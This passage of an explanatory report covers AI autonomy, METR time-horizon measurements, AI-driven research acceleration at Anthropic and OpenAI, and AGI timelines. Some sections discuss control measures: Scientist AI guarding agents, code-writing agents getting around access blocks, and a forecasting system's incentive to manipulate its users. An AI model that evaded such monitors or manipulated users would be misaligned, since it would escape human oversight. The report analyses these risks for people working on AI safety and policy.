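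According to Branwen's summary, Drexler also expected specialised systems to win commercially despite the benefits of agency. Since 2019, the leading developers have built general models rather than a separate one for each job, which counts against this prediction. But many people still choose bounded jobs for these models, as OpenAI's researchers mostly do, and that is fairly close to what Drexler described.

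### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories about what caused the data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. For example, a chemist might ask whether a compound will damage the liver. If one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 5% chance of damage, and a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 30% chance, the machine should return 12.5%. The system also separates whether a statement is true from the fact that somebody made it, since people lie and make mistakes.

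Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome can be very intelligent but have no affordances. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only report probabilities. Removing either goals or affordances should prevent most kinds of loss of control, but they restrict both in case one restriction fails.

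Bengio and colleagues rule out goals through the way the system learns. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system couldn't choose an answer for the effect it would have. Real training only approximates that solution. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it, but their paper is a research plan and doesn't test a working system.

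Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A short program could query it for the next action an agent would take to achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed in the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop and would use another copy of Scientist AI to block any question or answer whose estimated probability of harm is too high. They say that laws and treaties are also necessary. The block helps only while the operator leaves it on, so a thief with a copy of the model could remove it.

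Predictions can also change what they predict. When thousands of drivers follow the same navigation app, they create new traffic jams. Genewein and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a system whose sole aim is to reduce its future errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to manipulate its users into asking easier questions. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this incentive by training the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. They would also ask it about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. This should make the forecasts safer but sometimes less useful, since a driver, for example, wants to know how bad the traffic will be after everyone has heard the forecast.

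Scientist AI may be most useful as a guard on other people's AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. This could be much faster than human review, such as by a chemist with a three-day backlog, so it would weaken the economic case for letting agents act unchecked. People would still have to set the limit, and Bengio and colleagues say the guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches.

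### Forbidding some kinds of autonomy

Companies might adopt none of these designs voluntarily. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that developers should rule out the most autonomous systems altogether. They rank systems by how much the model controls the program it runs in:

- **Simple processor:** the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
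- **Router:** the model chooses between paths that a person has written.
- **Tool call:** the model chooses a function and the information to give it.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model decides which steps to take and when to stop, using functions that people have provided.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes and runs new code.

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last of these. With the others, developers control what code the agent can access and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way around such a block. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some people see full autonomy as part of AGI, or hope that powerful AI could compensate for human irrationality, but reply that if anyone does develop AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

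It is hard to decide where to draw the line. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, often in a closed environment where they can do little damage. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt these agents, depending on how tight the constraints are. An agent that can only use existing functions is a level lower on the scale, but it could still empty a bank account if one of those functions transfers money. A rule about permissions, such as which accounts and machines an agent can reach without approval, would probably fit the danger better. The drug project suggests that such limits need not slow the work much, since the agent with a budget and a list of permitted reactions still saved 48 of the 60 days.

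Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, proposed a different line in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants developers to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with one or two of these properties could still be very useful, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or a highly intelligent general adviser that does not act autonomously. Aguirre would enforce this limit partly through caps on the computing power for training and running models, and partly through stricter legal liability for systems with all three properties.

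All three properties come in degrees, and a short program could turn a brilliant general adviser into a system with the forbidden combination. Aguirre's caps partly avoid this problem because regulators can measure computing power without first agreeing on what autonomy is. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a given amount of computing will do in five years what takes about 240 times as much today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps to hold capability constant. Liability doesn't weaken in this way, but courts usually apply it only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes.

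## How much work can AI systems now do on their own?

How urgently AI autonomy needs limits depends partly on how much AI can already do without help. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model might finish those tasks in ten minutes, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long it can keep running.

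METR chose to measure length because agents often seemed to have the skills for each single step but struggled to string many steps together.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, and the shortest take a person a few seconds. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, gives a plain account of the method, which works roughly like this:

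1. People with the relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve) to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

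One way to write the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

The steepness of the curve matters a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR gave the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies that *k* is about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task and reaches 90% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no figures for 95% or 99%, which many employers would want. He is right that the 50% horizon doesn't describe reliable work, but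 it is still sensible to track because the point where a model succeeds half the time is usually easier to estimate than the point where it almost never fails.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the series in round numbers. The value for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

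| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours |

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing differ mostly because they cover different years. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 version of the tests, estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Four months is now a common round figure for the doubling time. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 35-fold if it doubled every seven months and 512-fold if it doubled every four.

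The newest values are also the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66 hours. If you take GPT-5's three hours as exact, the horizon doubled every three months between the two models, but the ends of the interval give doubling times of eight months and six weeks. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, asking people to believe METR when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

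The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and the best models came to solve many of the hardest ones. The few remaining failures determine where the curve falls, so one more success can move the horizon by hours. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The figure for Mythos Preview therefore shows that the model reached the limit of the test, but not how far past that limit it could go.

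In one of two independent analyses of the series, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact, even when only a few people tried the task. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because if everyone METR timed were twice as slow as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long and the growth rate wouldn't change.

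ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises almost steadily outside that range. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

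This makes recent progress look better, though I expected it to look worse. Models took 21 months to go from 4 minutes to 40, mostly over the flat stretch, and then 14 months to go from 40 minutes to 12 hours. Even if the true value for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the doubling time was shorter on the harder stretch. So the recent acceleration on these tasks is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

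### METR's update of November 2026

On November 20, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

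In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR nonetheless rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet METR's bar without being useful to its researchers.

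Training probably explains the difference. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can immediately check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that acceleration on three measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

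Human completion times are also difficult to measure for longer tasks. METR can pay several people to spend an hour on a task, but paying several to spend a month on one is much harder, so it has to rely more on estimates.

Another METR experiment compares costs instead of timing people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents can therefore make real progress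 on an open research problem. They got much less out of a large budget than people did, though the newest models might do better.

### What agents achieve inside OpenAI

Tests can only approximate a workplace, so OpenAI's records of its own research are valuable. According to OpenAI's November report, the rate at which agents succeeded without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

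The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Oddly, coding agents do worse at some kinds of coding than at communication, probably because a summary with small flaws can still be good enough, whereas one flaw can stop a large system from working.

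People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), when researchers named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some pretraining researchers (who work on the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

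An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes the researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time spent is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or 117 minutes, which is about a third less than doing the task without the agent. Delegating stops saving time once checking takes more than 83 minutes. Checking can take that long, since OpenAI's staff report that work that looks finished sometimes needs substantial correction.

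This helps explain why the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. That would pay for two days of a person's work at the $150 an hour METR assumed for its contest. In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. They evidently find agents valuable, but any who have to check every result are still doing part of the job themselves.

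### Is the benchmark trend misleading?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that company data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results to the latest models gives task lengths 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

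The benchmark horizon in this comparison is an estimate. Naam uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For OpenAI, this gives a benchmark horizon of about nine hours. The longest horizon he reports METR actually measuring is four hours, for Mythos Preview, and using that instead would make the ratio 15 to 1. Newer models would presumably do better than Mythos Preview, so the true ratio is probably between that and the ratio based on the nine-hour estimate.

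Part of the gap also comes from whose working time each organization uses. METR times people who are skilled but may be new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, OpenAI might count a three-hour METR task as 20 minutes. A full tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

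OpenAI itself warns that the overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of hard coding tasks, and three quarters of requests are for monitoring and the rest for hard coding, the overall success rate is 66%. If both rates then rise by ten percentage points, but researchers become more confident and use three quarters of their requests for hard coding, the overall rate falls to 49%. Researchers could instead learn to avoid requests that usually fail, which would make agents seem to improve faster than they do.

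The definition of success adds more doubt. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If OpenAI did the same in November, and 30 of every 100 outcomes were uncertain, the true rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. In July, OpenAI also shut down the service its training runs operated in, then restored it with significant new restrictions, which may have made some tasks harder for agents during the months Naam compares.

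None of this settles whether AI systems are improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's published rates gives a rough answer, assuming the shorter tasks take 2.8 hours and the longer ones 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours and 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, in line with METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months.

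These curves have only two points each, and 16 minutes is far outside the range they cover, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. But the pattern fits both sides of the argument, because agents at OpenAI are improving quickly at long tasks that they still often fail, and slowly at completing short ones reliably. The Decoder reported something similar about Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon set a record while its 80% horizon was similar to that of older models. Naam's case is therefore much stronger for work that has to be reliable than for work where an attempt is worthwhile even if it fails.

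### How long until a month-long task?

A working month is about 167 hours, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. Reaching it from the current horizon of *h* hours takes log₂(167/*h*) doublings. The table multiplies that number by a doubling time of four or seven months.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
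| METR's tasks, 80% success: 4 hours | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
| OpenAI's work, 50% success: 2 hours 10 minutes | 6.2 | 25 months | 44 months |
| OpenAI's work, 80% success: 16 minutes | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months |

METR's values date from early 2026 and OpenAI's from October. Starting METR's 80% row from a lower estimate for the same model, 3.1 hours instead of 4, would add only one to three months.

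Even the least favourable combination in the table reaches a month-long task in early 2032, well before the end of 2036. But if the 80% horizon at OpenAI really doubles only every 19 months, it won't reach a month until about 2041. It would have to double every 13 months or faster to get there by the end of 2036. Whether AI systems can do month-long tasks within ten years therefore depends more on how fast reliable performance grows than on today's gap between tests and real work.

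The calculation assumes that growth continues at a constant rate, but it may not. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. Growth could also speed up if AI makes AI research faster. The calculation also assumes that the doublings from day-long to month-long tasks will be no harder than earlier ones. Fithian's steady relationship above 30 minutes gives this assumption slight support, but it comes from tasks much shorter than a month.

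A model that reached 167 hours might still be unable to do a job for a month. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score all of the original tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since OpenAI's agents have improved at real tasks over the same period, but these differences are important.

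A programmer rarely spends a month on one task with complete instructions. On Monday a customer might report a fault that turns out to come from another team's code. The other team disagrees about how to fix it, and by Thursday the customer wants something else. The programmer has to decide what to work on, whom to ask and when the result is good enough, and colleagues may still disagree about whether it is.

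Mistakes also add up. If a month's work consisted of 20 one-day tasks, each depending on the last, an agent with an 80% chance of getting each task right would complete all 20 without an error only about 1% of the time. People notice and correct many of their mistakes at work. An agent that could do the same might manage the month with ordinary success rates on each task, but one that built on its first error would need somebody to check its work every day.

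## Is AI speeding up its own development, and would that bring AGI sooner?

A forecast that extends a past trend assumes that the trend's causes will continue at the same rate. That may not hold for AI research, because AI systems can do some of the research themselves. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research produces better AI, past trends will understate the speed of future progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In that case, the ten years to 2036 could contain far more than ten years of progress at today's pace.

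AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. A company might use AI to double its pace of research and then stay there, because each further improvement is harder to find than the last.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

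The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was less certain than this interval suggests. Most of the staff on the project came to think that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They still disagreed, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. A large acceleration was also surprising because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, so a faster pace normally requires a big increase in some input.

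METR is confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, so it wasn't the cause of the acceleration. METR estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though this number is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making its progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's low figure and 2.1 for its high one.

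People still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The staff's own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as gains for the company.

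Both figures could be right. Suppose a project used to take 55 days of people's work and 45 days of waiting for experiments. If the people worked 12 times as fast, the project would still take about 50 days, so the company would only double its pace.

METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, the lack of a bottleneck over 12 months is only weak evidence about 2036.

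### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

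Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His reason is sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell whether they would have read the evidence as METR did. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

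The published figure also depends on the period METR used as its baseline. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the ratio would be 1.9. If the earlier rate had been a more typical 13 points, the ratio would be about 1.5.

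The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card (a technical report on a model) for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that people who look only at released models can make a case for one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. A single jump would look like acceleration only for a while. METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which make a single jump less likely, although they cover only a few months.

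The most important limit is that the index consists of well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. Anthropic may be improving its models more slowly at messy work. METR also says its figure might be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

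Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI research automation at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models could now solve nearly all of its best tests.

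METR checked that part of the report against a private version and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous risk report. In a May review, METR wrote that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

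Anthropic changed its position on November 10, telling investors in an amendment to its share filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

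The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. If AI currently makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, the company is somewhat short of a doubling, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that Anthropic may already have reached one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it has. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands in relation to the policy.

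### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported that this share had grown from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so an independent check would be useful. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

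This extrapolation could easily fail. AI probably takes over the easiest work first, so the last quarter of the research may take much longer to automate than the first. A share of 26% also has less effect on speed than it might seem. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a doubling would then have to come from help with the other 74%, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. (This assumes that the share measures working time and that researchers don't use the time they save to take on extra work.)

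Another estimate is based on how much code engineers produce. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the increase still implies that coding agents have more than doubled how much a researcher at Anthropic gets done, but others at METR disagree.

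Under a common economic assumption, an eightfold increase in code can yield only a twofold increase in research output. If coding accounts for a third of research, output grows with the cube root of the amount of code. If coding accounts for only a fifth, output grows about 1.5 times. Both results assume, as Kwa does, that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, made in early 2026 before Mythos was announced, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. All of these figures concern individual researchers or engineers, so the gain in the company's overall progress should be smaller.

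### A simple model of feedback

Whether faster research leads to ever faster research depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the level of AI software, and suppose for now that AI does all the research.

- The total research needed to reach level *A* grows as *A*^(1/*r*). The lower *r* is, the faster research gets harder.
- AI supplies research at a rate proportional to *A*, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month.

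Each doubling of *A* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but AI supplies that research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which makes it quicker if *r* is above 1 and slower if *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
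| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 39 months | 53 years |

In the model, a modest difference in *r* determines whether software improves a thousandfold by the early 2030s or only by about 2080. With *r* at 1.2, the predicted improvement becomes infinite after about nine years. That is impossible, so the model must leave something out.

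It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. A thousand AI researchers still need computers to test their ideas. Suppose the supply of research grows only as *A*^*a*, where *a* is less than 1 because the researchers improve but their computers don't. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.2, the value that led to infinity before, and *a* is 0.5, the product is 0.6. Each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows.

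Better algorithms may ease this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Developers also keep buying more computing power, which can keep progress rapid even when the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

Human judgement is another limit. If people have to decide which questions to study and which results to believe, and AI can't speed up those decisions, the supply of research eventually stops growing. Each doubling would then take 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the one before, or 1.78 times when *r* is 1.2. But this limit might be a long way off. If these decisions take up 2% of today's research time, research could become almost 50 times as fast before they stopped it from speeding up further.

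Some steps also have to happen in order, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits on parallel work could delay a runaway process even after AI does all the research.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built a series of richer models on the same principle. They describe each feedback loop as a chain of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another grows by 1%, and *r* and *a* above are examples. Multiplying the elasticities around each loop shows whether progress accelerates. Their rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough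 for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, because AI can give research a large boost that doesn't compound. But Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation in September, before METR's assessment, and the new data might raise their estimate. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns.

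Mowshowitz goes further and writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or developers could hit a bottleneck. A year of faster benchmark progress is weak evidence for such a short timeline, especially when people still make most of the important research decisions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gives direct evidence that those decisions are hard to automate. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and developers have trained better models since. Still, the agents failed at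 the part of research that the simplest feedback model assumes AI can do.

OpenAI's released models also show little acceleration. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 14 to 15 for the best models since 2024. If heavy use of AI had doubled OpenAI's pace as well, the difference should be much larger. OpenAI might have had stronger unreleased models, as Anthropic did, so this comparison can't rule out a recent speed-up. But it does suggest that the acceleration at one company is not yet industry-wide.

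### What this does to a ten-year forecast

METR's trend, in which time horizons double every four months, already includes much of the speed-up from AI, because developers built the recent models with its help. Making the trend twice as fast to account for that help would therefore count much of the speed-up twice. Only further acceleration would make the dates earlier than the trend implies.

Further acceleration matters most for the slowest trend, OpenAI's 80% time horizon, which on a rough estimate reaches a working month in about 2041. If that progress became 1.3 times as fast from now on, the date would move to early 2038, and if it became twice as fast, to early 2034.

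Forecasts of when AI research will be automated vary by several years. Kwa's simple model from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, roughly five years later than Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data. Both dates are well before the end of 2036, so if either is right, a feedback loop would still have time to affect when AGI arrives.

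But faster research doesn't necessarily bring AGI closer by the same amount. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI might become much better at improving narrow capabilities without improving broad ones.

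## What are the best arguments that autonomous AGI is more than ten years away?

The trends in task length and research speed describe things that current methods already do fairly well. They would be a poor guide to 2036 if AGI also needs an ability those methods can't provide, or if developers run short of the money, chips and electricity that drove recent progress. Some researchers also expect organisations to take decades to put capable AI to use. That could be true even if AGI arrived next year, so it is mostly a claim about AGI's effects.

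### Abilities that present methods may lack

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that nobody could yet hire an AI agent as they would an intern, because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer well and didn't learn on the job. Training leaves a model with only a "hazy recollection" of what it read, stored in its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The current conversation is more like working memory, and it disappears when the conversation ends. An intern who hears on Monday that the biggest client hates phone calls will still know it in June. An agent can leave itself a note, but notes are a poor substitute for skill built up over months of practice.

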